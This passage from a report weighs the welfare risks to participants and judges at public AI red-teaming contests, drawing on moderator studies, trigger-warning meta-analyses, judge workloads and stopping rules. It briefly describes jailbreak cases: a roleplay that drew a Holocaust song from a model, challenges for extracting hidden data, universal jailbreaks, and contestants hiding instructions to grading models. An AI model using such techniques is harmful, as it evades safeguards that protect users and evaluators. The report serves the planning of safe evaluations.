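Even that figure may not hold for moderators in general. Spence and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. Moderators who were struggling may have been especially keen or reluctant to answer. The survey also had no comparison group.

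Moderators who saw distressing material every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good working environment protects people. This is plausible, but they also acknowledged that difficulty disengaging from work may be a symptom of distress. If so, adjusting for guilt about breaks would hide part of the effect of exposure. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the research with moderators at an international company and again found more distress among those exposed more often.

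*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used more specific measures with two groups of moderators. The first was an international sample of 166, sought through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The second was 19 moderators in the Seattle area, whom the study compared with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. About 26% of the moderators in each group scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD. For depression, the figures were 48.5% in the international group and 42.1% in Seattle.

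Trained interviewers also assessed the Seattle group. Five of the 19 moderators had passed the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but only one met the diagnostic criteria at interview, so the questionnaire figures are better evidence of symptoms than of a diagnosable disorder. With so few people, one case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 26%.

The moderators' PTSD severity at interview was only about five points higher than the comparison group's on an 80-point scale. That difference was 1.5 standard deviations, which psychologists would normally call a very large effect, but interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma. Just one of the 26 comparison workers had such a trauma, so the rest would have scored zero however they felt. The finding on mood disorders is more convincing, though the numbers are small. Three of the 19 moderators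 had a mood disorder at the time, and none of the comparison workers did.

Gauthier and colleagues then examined which factors predicted worse symptoms among the moderators. Daily hours spent on distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression in either sample. Workers who described a better workplace culture were less depressed, with standardised coefficients of −0.16 and −0.32 in the two samples. (A coefficient of −0.32 means that symptoms are about a third of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation of better culture.) Negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" predicted symptoms much more strongly, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.74. Moderators who coped by avoiding their problems also tended to have worse symptoms.

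These results do not show that exposure is harmless. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, perhaps because employers limited it, so the study could not compare light exposure with very heavy exposure. The evidence on workplace culture is also limited, because culture did not predict symptoms three months later. Negative thoughts did, but they are also a symptom of depression, so part of that link may be earlier depression predicting later depression. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some may have been unwell already.

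### How poorly researchers measure the harm

Moderators have also sued their employers. Meta paid $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed PTSD on the job, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) puts such awards in the tens of millions of dollars. The settlements show that the risk is serious enough to cost employers large sums, but they do not show what proportion of moderators become ill.

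Gonzalez and Matias looked for better ways to estimate the psychological risk to content reviewers. They identified 1,673 potentially relevant papers and reviewed 143 that had tested psychological measures in related occupations. Only 12 measures seemed adaptable to content reviewers, and the evidence that they work in the regions where many reviewers live had serious gaps. Researchers studying reviewers have also reached little agreement about what to measure.

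Spence and colleagues measured general distress and wrote their own 17-item scale for secondary trauma, because existing scales did not cover everything they wanted to measure. Gauthier and colleagues used standard scales for PTSD and depression. Neither study measured moral injury, which may be the more relevant harm for people who write abusive prompts.

### Why eliciting may differ from viewing

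Moral injury means lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts against one's own values. Content moderators mostly witness such acts, but Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers take part in them, because they have to imagine a malicious user, write what that user would write, keep going until the model complies, and document the result. The researchers call this work "interactional labor". A red-teamer whose prompt succeeds has helped create the harmful text, and may wonder what their skill at this reveals about them.

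Studies of American veterans suggest that taking part in violence can be worse than watching it. Veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have raised rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. Red-teaming differs from both cases because participants only send words to a machine and do not kill people or animals.

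Pendse and colleagues answer this objection with the 2006 study in which Mel Slater and colleagues had people give electric shocks to a character they knew was virtual. It was a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks that were secretly fake. Slater's team replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman who protested as the shocks grew stronger. Of the 34 participants, 23 could see and hear her, and 11 communicated with her only by text. Even the text-only group showed significant physical stress, though less than the others.

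The experiment supports only the narrow claim that people still react to a victim they know is artificial. It measured stress during the task, not guilt weeks later. It also differs from most elicitation challenges because the virtual woman appeared to suffer from what the participant did. A chatbot producing racist abuse is in the abuser's role, and nobody in the conversation appears to be hurt. The closest parallel would be a challenge in which participants torment a character who begs them to stop. Milgram's design also depended on an authority telling people to continue, whereas participants in a well-run contest can move on to another topic.

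Interviews provide more direct support. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI models, and interviewed 22. One interviewee described having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how the writers talked. Another found it reassuring to use prompts from a prepared list because they could tell themselves they had not come up with the prompts. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people who were better at red-teaming could feel worse about what they had made the model produce.

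These accounts suggest that writing the prompts affects some people, but they come from very few red-teamers. Only seven interviewees and nine survey respondents did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work. Across all survey respondents, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. Pendse and colleagues say red-teamers report nightmares, intrusive thoughts and PTSD symptoms, but Zhang and colleagues mostly did not separate red-teamers' symptoms from those of moderators and labellers.

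*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also draws on the same interviews in its discussion of moral injury, so a reader who finds the claim in several papers may overestimate its independent support. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical research on how red-teaming affects people. Pendse and colleagues also quote two red-teamers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the work takes "a deep emotional toll". Their example was an image of a dead face, which participants would not see at a text-only event.

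The best evidence for a short session is still the study by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 South Koreans spent 45 minutes eliciting stereotypes about graduates of universities like their own. Participants' distress was 1.08 standard deviations higher after the session than before, and their negative emotion was almost exactly one standard deviation higher. Both are large effects. Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group (0.47). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

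The interviews help to explain the results. Some participants took the model's replies as a summary of what everybody secretly believed about them. One said, "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Another hesitated to write discriminatory prompts because doing so conflicted with their values, and felt a bit guilty about presenting other people's experiences as their own. This is close to what Pendse and colleagues predict, but guilt felt on the day must last to count as moral injury. The researchers did not repeat their measurements, so the study cannot show how long the guilt or the distress lasted.

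### Evidence that most people cope

Ganguli and colleagues concluded from surveys and informal feedback that the 324 crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models in its 2022 red-teaming study enjoyed the task and "did not experience significant negative emotions". Many felt they were helping to make AI less harmful. These findings count against the idea that writing hostile prompts is inherently damaging, but the workers chose their own topics and could avoid whatever bothered them.

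The study is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write much more fluently and Kim and colleagues' participants judged realistic, humanlike replies to be more harmful. The crowdworkers also selected themselves. Anyone who disliked the work could stop after one set of five conversations, so the people who carried on were probably those it bothered least. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or about 620 each.

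Psychologists have studied a similar risk in research that asks people about rape, combat or abuse, where ethics boards have worried that the questions alone could do harm. *Does It Hurt to Ask?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Anna Jaffe and colleagues, combined 70 samples with nearly 74,000 participants. It found that such research can cause some immediate distress, but not extreme distress. Participants generally found the experience positive and did not regret it. Those with a history of trauma or PTSD tended to be more upset, but were also generally glad to have taken part.

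A person can be upset by an activity and still think it was worth doing, as many of Kim and colleagues' participants did. A history of trauma is not in itself a reason for an organiser to turn somebody away. But the people in those studies were describing their own experiences to a researcher who had reason to be tactful. Nobody asked them to write abuse in the voice of an attacker, so the meta-analysis does not test the claim about moral injury.

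### What zero requests for a therapist can show

AI Village reported that none of the roughly 2,200 participants at DEF CON 2023 asked for the on-call therapist. This is the only such figure from a large public event.

If each participant independently has the same probability *p* of asking for help, the probability that none of *n* participants asks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest value that is still reasonably compatible with no requests. For large *n*, that value is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 2,200 participants, it is 3/2,200, or about 0.14%.

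An organiser can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of requests for the therapist at an event like this one is below 0.14%. Even at that upper limit, the 300 participants in the hypothetical event would make only 0.4 requests on average, and there would be about a one-in-three chance of anyone making one.

The rate of requests for help depends on how many people are distressed and what share of them ask for help. Because nobody knows that share, the figure does not put an upper limit on how many people were distressed. The table shows how much distress would be consistent with the DEF CON result under different assumptions about the share.

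| Share of distressed people who would ask for the therapist | Highest share of participants who could have been distressed | Number out of 2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27% | 6 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 30 |
| 1% | 14% | 300 |

The last row is plausible. A participant had to know about the therapist, decide that their feelings were serious enough, and ask for help at a crowded hacking conference, perhaps in front of friends. Participants had only 50 minutes at the laptop, and someone who felt worse that night or the following week would have been unlikely to come back. Some may have talked to a friend instead, which would help them but leave no record.

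Kim and colleagues' results show that requests for support can differ greatly from the distress people feel. Five of their 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt tense or hopeless about the future. All 20 had contact details for free counselling for a week, and the team could put anyone with lasting distress directly in touch with a professional. Nobody reported lasting distress, which may mean that everyone recovered quickly or that some participants did not tell the researchers.

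DEF CON 2023 was also fairly mild, as the organisers avoided common triggers and had dropped image models. AI Village concluded that upsetting outputs are probably not a concern with publicly released text models, but that goes further than the evidence. The lack of requests for support suggests that obvious crises were rare, which is useful for deciding how many therapists to hire. To find less obvious distress, the organisers would have needed to ask participants how they felt.

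### How many attendees may already have PTSD

Some participants will already have PTSD when they arrive. According to surveys cited by Gauthier and colleagues, between 0.2% and 8.4% of the general population had the disorder in the past year. At those rates, an organiser can expect between fewer than one and about 25 people with PTSD among 300 attendees. At 4%, near the middle of the range, there would be 12.

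Kim and colleagues' recruitment provides another rough estimate. They turned away seven of 117 interested people because a questionnaire suggested a risk of reviving a past trauma. The same proportion of 300 people would be about 18. Not all of them would necessarily have PTSD, because the questionnaire asked about symptoms and the researchers were deliberately cautious. Still, this estimate also suggests that an organiser should plan for perhaps a dozen or more vulnerable people.

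Neither estimate predicts how many people the event will harm. People who come to a hacking contest may be more or less likely to have PTSD than the general population, and those who read an honest warning may decide to stay away. The risk also depends on the topic. Someone who has survived a sexual assault may be comfortable with a challenge about fraud but not with one about sexist abuse. People with PTSD can still make sensible decisions about which challenges to attempt.

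### Participants who attend one session

The moderator studies are a poor guide to the effects of attending a single session. The international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study averaged three hours a day sorting distressing material, or 15 hours in a five-day week, which equals 18 sessions of 50 minutes. Zhang and colleagues' red-teamers also had a median of 15 hours a week.

The material also differs. About two-thirds of the international moderators and nearly 90% of those in Seattle reviewed child abuse, which the hypothetical event excludes. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023), 11 moderators who had seen sexual abuse of children described intrusive thoughts about it, avoidance of children, and growing cynicism. There is no good reason to expect such symptoms from an hour of eliciting false claims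 about politicians.

Short exposures can upset people. In *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on a technique for protecting moderators, 202 people recruited online judged 32 images, most of them violent or otherwise disturbing. Their average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24. In the five minutes afterward, they reported an average of nearly ten intrusive thoughts about the images. McDonough and colleagues point out that asking people to watch for intrusive thoughts may have caused some of them, and a few people with very high counts raised the average. The experiment did not follow participants beyond the session, and text would probably have had a weaker effect than images.

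For most people at a 50-minute text event, then, the likely harm is temporary distress. A lasting disorder is unlikely, but no study has measured the probability. The risk is higher for people whose own group the challenge targets. Kim and colleagues' rate of five in 20 is not a reliable basis for expecting 75 serious reactions among 300 people. All 20 of their participants spent the whole session insulting a group they belonged to, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. The researchers had also screened out the most vulnerable applicants, which would make the rate lower than at an event open to everyone.

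### Repeat contestants online

The occupational studies are more relevant to people who enter online contests lasting weeks. In the Gray Swan contest where 464 people averaged 585 chats each, the average contestant would have spent nearly 20 hours chatting over about two weeks if each chat took two minutes. That is about two-thirds of the hours that the median red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study would work in the same period, and the keenest contestants presumably did far more.

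Working conditions may matter as much as hours. Spence and colleagues found less distress among moderators who had supportive colleagues and heard how their work helped people. A contestant working alone at home late at night may have neither, although an active online community could provide some support. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse. The correlation was moderate (0.43) and does not show whether the work caused the poor sleep, but prize contests encourage people to work for long stretches.

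The contestants in that contest were trying to hijack software agents, so the content was much less upsetting than what moderators see. Frustration may be the bigger problem in such contests. Kim and colleagues found that the participants most frustrated by the task also had the largest increases in negative emotion. A long-running contest on racist abuse or self-harm would be much closer to the work that Pendse and colleagues worry about. Anthropic's 50 most active crowdworkers produced a similar number of attacks per person with no reported ill effects, so harm is not inevitable. But people who keep playing are not necessarily fine, since some may continue for the money or the ranking.

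### Judges

The moderator studies apply most directly to judges, because both judges and moderators have to look at harmful material closely enough to make a decision about it. The main difference is that a judge in the hypothetical event reads only 33 to 67 submissions over two days, whereas some moderators handle up to a thousand items in a shift.

A judge would read more than the number of submissions suggests, however, because each submission can contain many turns. Accepted submissions at DEF CON 2023 averaged nearly nine turns, according to AI Village. At that length, a judge in the hypothetical event would read roughly 300 to 600 turns. Even with the lower workload, a judge would make about as many separate decisions as McDonough and colleagues' experiment involved, and that experiment raised people's anxiety on the same day. An organiser should therefore expect some judges to be upset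 during the event, even though text is milder than photographs.

Judges do not write the abusive prompts, so they have less reason to fear moral injury. But they may still feel responsible, for example if they award points for a clever piece of racism and then see more like it. Judges from the group under attack may find the work hardest. They are also valuable as judges. In research cited by Kim and colleagues, people rated conversations about their own group as more harmful than outsiders did. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted diverse teams for this reason, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive claims about oneself could have a long-term effect.

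A judge who works at one event is unlikely to develop the problems that moderators report after years in the job. Someone who judges every weekend, or who reads logs for months afterwards as part of the university team, will face a risk closer to a moderator's. Some judges will also start out more vulnerable. If each of the 30 judges has a 4% chance of having PTSD, the chance that at least one has it is about 70%.

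## Limiting exposure for participants and judges

Organisers can do the most to protect people before the event starts. A counsellor can only soften the effect of a racist story once someone has read it, whereas a topic that the organisers exclude is much less likely to come up. But excluding a topic also means that the event doesn't test how the models handle it. Many safeguards involve a similar trade-off, and researchers have tested few of them.

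### Topics, models and media

At DEF CON 2023, AI Village worried most that a model would go badly wrong without provocation. In a rehearsal, a remark about three children's ages produced a kidnapping story, which even someone avoiding that subject would have seen. That model was open-source, and the organiser would not have put it into a product, so using the companies' own models probably reduced the danger. The organisers also avoided common triggers, switched from images to text and had a therapist on call.

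*Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides on early results, lists all 21 challenges. None called for self-harm content, sexual content or graphic violence. But one involved getting a model to excuse abuses such as honour killings and child marriage, and any harmful response counted in two others.

Most participants chose milder tasks. The three most popular were finding a hidden credit card number, getting a model to get a sum wrong, and talking it into granting administrator rights. Together they made up 31% of conversations. The challenge on human rights abuses made up 3%, or 529 conversations, which is about 66 for each of the eight developers. The event therefore produced little evidence on its most upsetting topic and none from a challenge on self-harm, where a chatbot's mistakes can be most dangerous.

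Limiting the topics did not fully control the content. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a student who asked a model to play an actor portraying Hitler in a musical, and received a love song about the Holocaust. At least one of the models had few safeguards, if any. An organiser can identify such a model in rehearsal and lose little by excluding it, because its developer hardly needs 300 volunteers to show that an unguarded model will produce harmful content.

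Dropping image models limited the contest more, because participants using only text models could not look for two image faults that AI Village had demonstrated at DEF CON in 2022. AI Village had demonstrated bias by showing visitors 1,000 generated pictures of "surgeons" and 1,000 of "nurses". It had also shown them that asking for a picture much larger than a model's training images could produce disturbing results, such as a hand with eight fingers.

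Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest that began in 2023, included image generation, which DEF CON had given up. Its organisers asked people to find prompts that look harmless but make an image model produce something unsafe, which is very close to the failure that worried AI Village. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler* that the first round produced over 10,000 prompt-image pairs. The organisers warned participants about the pictures and pointed them to coping advice and sources of support. However, participants had to look after themselves, and the organisers of an online contest cannot see whether anyone does.

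### Blurred and grey images

Organisers who keep images can make them less vivid. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviews the experiments on this. Two of the researchers who wrote it worked for TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators. In one experiment, 40 university students reacted less strongly to pictures that were small or blurred. A follow-up found that blurring also reduced the skin's electrical response, a physical sign of arousal. In another experiment, unpleasant pictures distracted people less in grey than in colour.

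Researchers have also tested greyscale and blurring on moderation tasks. Moderators at Google had more positive feelings when they viewed content in greyscale, and could still identify the most violent images. Blurring irritated them, but Das and colleagues got a better result in 2020 with a tool that let people control the blur. Negative emotion was lowest when the image stayed blurred or became clear only under the mouse pointer, and the interactive versions did not make people slower or less accurate.

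The evidence for blurring and greyscale is better than for most safeguards, but it covers only mood during or just after the task. These studies did not measure whether blurring prevents nightmares a month later. Greyscale can also hide what a judge is looking for, such as a model's tendency to give criminals darker skin. An image event should therefore show pictures blurred and grey at first and let viewers remove both effects.

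For text, an organiser could hide each reply behind a label such as "racist abuse, strong language" until the reader clicks. This could plausibly help, since a psychologist at Facebook argued that moderators benefit simply from controlling what they see, but the image experiments did not test it. Hiding replies would also slow participants in a timed contest.

### Screening, opt-outs and warnings

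Screening can keep out people whom the content might seriously harm. Kim and colleagues used a trauma questionnaire for this when they recruited 20 people to elicit stereotypes. At a public event, the same method would mean collecting health information from hundreds of strangers, and it could exclude someone from a fraud challenge because of an assault years ago. A private checklist would be less intrusive. Volunteers would read a few questions about recent nightmares, bereavement or abuse, decide which topics to avoid and keep their answers to themselves. This approach is untested and relies on the volunteers' judgment.

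Opt-outs also affect coverage. If women avoid the challenge on sexist abuse, the remaining testers may miss insults that women would have recognised. The organiser can count how many people skip each topic, without recording names, and then recruit more testers or pay specialists for the neglected topics.

Researchers have tested warnings far more thoroughly. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined 12 reports on trigger warnings, which tell people that material may bring back bad experiences. Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* summarises the results, using *d* for the difference between people with and without a warning, in standard deviations.

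| Outcome | Effect of a warning (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Distress while waiting to see it | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Understanding the material | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

In studies of trigger warnings, the warnings made people more anxious beforehand and no less upset afterwards. Most of the studies randomly assigned people to receive a warning or not, according to National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, and most samples consisted of trauma survivors, the people warnings are supposed to help. But the participants were mainly Western adults, and most studies measured their reactions immediately, in a single session.

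The results count against AI Village's view that disturbing content is acceptable "when you're expecting it". They also contradict people's expectations of how they would respond to a warning. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 22% thought it would draw them towards it.

An organiser should still describe the content, because people are entitled to know what they are agreeing to. The small effect on avoidance may not apply to a contest that offers another topic for the same number of points. But the organiser cannot count the description as protection or use it to justify nastier challenges. The meta-analysis did not cover generic warnings such as film ratings, so it does not show that they work any better.

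### Session limits and room layout

Nobody knows how much harmful content a person can safely read in a day. The Facebook psychologist acknowledged this when a journalist asked about moderators. Even material that isn't extreme can cause distress. Steiger and colleagues mention people who labelled ordinary news articles so intensively that some had nightmares. Their managers then set aside an hour every other week for painting, a walk or a museum visit. Police investigators who handled child abuse material also recommended limiting daily exposure and alternating it with other tasks. These are reports from experienced workers, and no one has compared a 25-minute session with a 50-minute one.

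GSMA divides its contest into three or four 25-minute sessions, each with 20 to 30 people, and participants change models between sessions. This gives everyone a natural point to stop, although the total can reach 100 minutes. DEF CON 2023 gave participants one 50-minute session, but they could queue again. Stanford student Cody Ho entered five times and achieved two of the four winning scores, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Five full sessions would have taken over four hours. Limiting session length does little to reduce exposure for the most eager competitors unless the organiser also limits the number of sessions.

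For easier challenges, AI Village recommends limiting the number of turns so that participants have to try several approaches instead of continuing one conversation until the model fails. Judges would also have less to read. However, short sessions may miss failures that appear only in long conversations.

The organiser should use a room with a door, turn the screens towards the walls and fit privacy filters, all of which would have almost no effect on the test. The hypothetical event admits only adults, but other people may walk past. About 2,500 people were queuing in the hallways before the 2023 contest opened, and an 11-year-old was among those who took part. After DEF CON, AI Village considered online demonstrations for people in the queue, which should use harmless examples. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public leaderboard of successful reports so that newcomers can see what a good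 one looks like. The leaderboard could describe each fault without displaying the output.

### Why judges need more protection

Judges read only what participants have already picked out as harmful, and they read far more of it than a typical participant sees. The hypothetical event has 1,000 submissions and 30 judges. If three judges read each submission, as GSMA's rules require, each judge reads 100 submissions, and each participant submits about three. At DEF CON 2023 lengths, 100 submissions contain nearly 900 messages, whereas a participant would exchange about 73 messages and write half of them.

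The 2023 DEF CON contest may have been much harder on its judges. Seven judges scored it, according to the newsletter that reported Ho's five entries, and participants made 6,384 submissions. Even if only one judge read each submission, that is an average of about 912 per judge in two and a half days.

The Howard University rehearsal provides a better staffing ratio of one grader for every five people playing. If all 300 participants in the hypothetical event played at once, they would need 60 judges. In 12 sessions of 25 people, they would need five at a time. But AI Village found that one person could do the initial sorting, while final grades needed more than one. If three judges read every submission, the organiser would need about 15 on duty. Each of the 30 judges would then work six of the 12 sessions and read for five hours over two days, at about three minutes per submission.

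Some submissions need several judges. In 2023, one participant got a model to say that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this met the challenge on human worth. Other submissions, such as a made-up volcano, need no such debate. The organiser can therefore use a second judge only when the first accepts a submission, and a third only when those two disagree. At DEF CON 2023, judges accepted about 42% of submissions. The last row of this table uses that rate and assumes, for illustration, that the second judge disagrees a fifth of the time.

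| Reading rule in the hypothetical event | Total readings | Readings per judge |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads each submission | 1,000 | 33 |
| Three judges read each submission | 3,000 | 100 |
| More judges only when needed | About 1,500 | About 50 |

The third rule halves the work, but it lets one careless judge reject a good submission. Participants should be able to appeal, which would add some readings. McGregor and colleagues used a similar system at DEF CON 2024, where a submission received a full review only after passing quicker checks. They sent back most of the 200 reports at the first stage because the faults described were not significant enough.

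Clear submissions also reduce how much judges have to read. AI Village's *Rubric* for the 2024 event was meant to speed up grading because the organisers feared being overwhelmed. McGregor and colleagues wanted software that would let participants label each output, for example as toxic or non-toxic, and called this the most powerful addition an organiser could make. If a participant marks the harmful reply, the judge can go straight to it and read the rest only if the context matters.

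Judges also need a choice of topics. The software should keep a separate queue for each category and let judges leave one without explaining why. It should not automatically send racist abuse to judges from the group being abused, even though they may be the best at assessing it. Organisers will need to recruit spare judges to maintain coverage when others opt out. At DEF CON 2024, organisers required submissions in English from the second day because judges had trouble with languages such as Japanese and Korean, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. That spared the judges some work, but participants could no longer submit faults that appear only in those languages.

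Varying the content each judge reviews may also help. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers varied projects, based on research on social workers. A judge could alternate between 20 minutes of hate speech and 20 minutes of false claims about geography. Judges who assess weapons-related outputs need further restrictions.

### Letting software grade first

Software could screen submissions before anyone reads them. McGregor and colleagues tried several automated scoring methods in 2024 and found them "more confusing than useful". Of the images that people considered harmful in Adversarial Nibbler, automated checks labelled 14% as safe. If a text filter had the same miss rate and rejected submissions without human review, the hypothetical event would lose about 59 of its roughly 420 valid submissions.

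The lost submissions could be the most valuable, because a developer may use a similar filter in its product, and an output that the filter misses could also reach the public. Likely examples are coded insults and stereotypes that depend on local knowledge, which many organisers invite the public specifically to find.

Both results predate current models, which would probably grade better. An organiser should measure this, for example by having judges read a random 100 of the submissions that the software rejected. If they find no valid ones, the organiser can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rejected submissions are valid. This still exposes judges to some of the rejected material, but much less than reading all of it would. Participants, who are there to fool models, may also hide instructions to the grading model in their submissions.

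Software is more dependable for sorting submissions than for rejecting them. It can group near-duplicates, so that a judge reads one version of a repeated jailbreak instead of ten. It can also label the likely topic and severity of each submission, which helps the organiser divide the worst material among judges. Judges should still be able to correct the labels.

### Support on site and debriefing

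A counsellor who sits in a quiet room with an open door would be easier to approach than an on-call therapist like the one at DEF CON 2023, particularly if the room has drinks and chairs for people who just want a break. The test would lose only some of the participants' time.

Much of the evidence on support comes from ordinary employment. Steiger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of workplace counselling in which 80% of employees were satisfied and psychological symptoms improved. A two-year study of police officers also found favourable results for a programme combining relaxation with imagined practice of difficult situations. Another meta-analysis found that stress programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, improved well-being, and it attributed the improvement to this approach rather than to simple distraction.

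None of these findings comes from a trial with content moderators, and the police programme is a poor model for a volunteer who attends for 50 minutes. The findings are more relevant to judges who work at many events. A ten-minute breathing exercise before a contest is harmless and perhaps pleasant, but it is not a tested treatment.

Support from colleagues may matter more than a counsellor. In a survey of moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and so were those whose employer made mental health services available. Using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress, but the people who seek counselling are often the most upset, so this does not show that counselling failed. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared their employer would hear about it. The counsellor at an elicitation event should therefore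 report nothing about individuals to the organiser, except in an emergency.

Pendse and colleagues borrow a debriefing practice from theatre. Actors who play disturbing characters sometimes "de-role", or do something to separate themselves from the part, and then discuss how it felt. Participants could log out of a contest username, move to another room and talk with others who attempted the same topic. No one appears to have tested this with red-teamers.

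One reason to keep debriefing sessions voluntary and light comes from a 2002 Cochrane review of trials of single-session debriefing after traumatic events. Suzanna Rose and colleagues found that it did not prevent PTSD, and in one trial the people who received it were more likely to have the disorder a year later. The people in these trials had been through events far worse than a chatbot contest, but staff should still not ask anyone to retell the worst thing they read. They can explain where the results will go, and later tell participants and judges which faults the developers fixed.

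### Signs of trouble and a stopping rule

Upset people may not notice that they need a break. Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching moderators for slower reactions and falling efficiency, and asking them for quick distress ratings. They would share the results with the moderator but not the employer. Pendse and colleagues describe a method from journalism in which people learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the point of the work or feeling sick. A judge who starts accepting everything, or spends ten minutes on a submission that should take three, may also need to stop.

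The organiser should track how many people across the event skip a topic, leave early or ask to change queues. A sudden rise suggests that a model has started producing worse material than the notice described.

The hypothetical event could ask participants to rate their distress from 0 to 10 before they start, halfway through and at the end, and ask judges to do so every 25 minutes. The following thresholds are invented and would need adjusting after a rehearsal:

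- A person takes a break if their rating rises by three points or reaches seven. They choose whether to return, and to which topic.
- Staff pause a challenge for everyone if three of the 25 people in a session reach that threshold.
- Staff pause it immediately if one person needs urgent help, or if a model repeatedly produces content outside the listed topics.

Stopping a session only when three participants reach the threshold prevents constant false alarms. If each participant independently has a 2% chance of reaching it, three or more will do so in about 1% of sessions. If the chance rises to 20%, the rule stops about 90% of sessions. The rule is less reliable when only a few people attempt the most upsetting topic, so staff should also check the ratings for each topic.

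The person who applies the rule should not work for a sponsor or answer to the person running the scoreboard. Participants in a paused session should get another topic or extra time, because they will hide their distress if reporting it makes everyone lose points. Stopping reduces coverage and may happen just as a serious fault appears, but a few paid specialists can investigate that fault later.

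### A follow-up survey

To find unreported harm, the organiser has to ask everyone. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, a study of 123 students who read a passage about physical and sexual assault, suggests when to ask. The students' distress was highest immediately after reading and lower after two days and two weeks, whatever kind of warning they had received. Students with probable PTSD were more distressed at all three points, probably because of the symptoms they already had.

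The hypothetical event should therefore survey people at the end of the session, two days later and two weeks later. It should survey judges again after three months, the interval at which Gauthier and colleagues followed up with moderators. The survey can be short, but it should repeat the distress rating and ask about unwanted memories of the content, poor sleep, and guilt or shame about what the person wrote. It should also ask, "Did you want to talk to someone but decide not to?" The answers would help to estimate the share of upset people who ask for help, which is missing from the DEF CON 2023 result.

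A comparison group would help separate the effects of the content from those of a tiring conference. The organiser could randomly assign participants to the first or second day, then ask both groups the same questions on the second morning, before the second group takes part. This design can measure only short-term effects, because everyone will have taken part by that evening.

Suppose 180 of the 300 participants reply after two weeks. If 2% of the people who reply have lasting symptoms, there is a 97% chance that the survey will find at least one of them. The 120 who do not reply are harder to assess, since they may be fine or may not want to think about the event. A small payment and a two-question reminder would get some of them to reply. If the people who reply late are noticeably worse off than those who replied early, the organiser should assume that those who never reply include more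 people in difficulty.

The survey should use random codes instead of names and show the counsellor's number on every page. Staff will not know who wrote each response, so anyone who wants a call should be able to leave a phone number on a separate form. If the university team plans to publish the answers, it should include the survey in its letter to the IRB.

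## Containing weapons instructions and agents' actions

A racist story mostly harms the people who read it, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent could help somebody elsewhere to kill people, even if they upset nobody at the event. Counsellors and shorter sessions don't reduce that danger, so an organiser who allows weapons-related challenges also has to control who obtains the answers.

### Accuracy, novelty and reach

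Accurate instructions for making a weapon are an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, so false instructions fall outside the definition. A made-up recipe for a chemical weapon breaks the model developer's rules and might injure anyone who tries it, but it does not help someone who wants to poison people.

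A rough formula shows what else matters:

added risk ≈ *n* × Δ*p* × *H*

Here *n* is the number of people who obtain the answer and want to use it, Δ*p* is how much the answer raises each person's chance of success, and *H* is the harm if one succeeds. The answer's accuracy and novelty determine Δ*p*, and its reach determines *n*. Nobody can estimate these terms reliably, but because they are multiplied together, an organiser can remove most of the risk by bringing any one of them close to zero. For example, a fact from a school textbook hardly raises anyone's chance of success, however many people read it. An original shortcut could raise it a lot, but does little harm if only two trustworthy specialists ever see it.

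A prompt that elicits a harmful answer can be more dangerous than the answer itself. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden questions, may contain no chemistry, but anyone who has it can use it to ask their own questions, including ones the organiser would never have set.

### Whether the answers add to public sources

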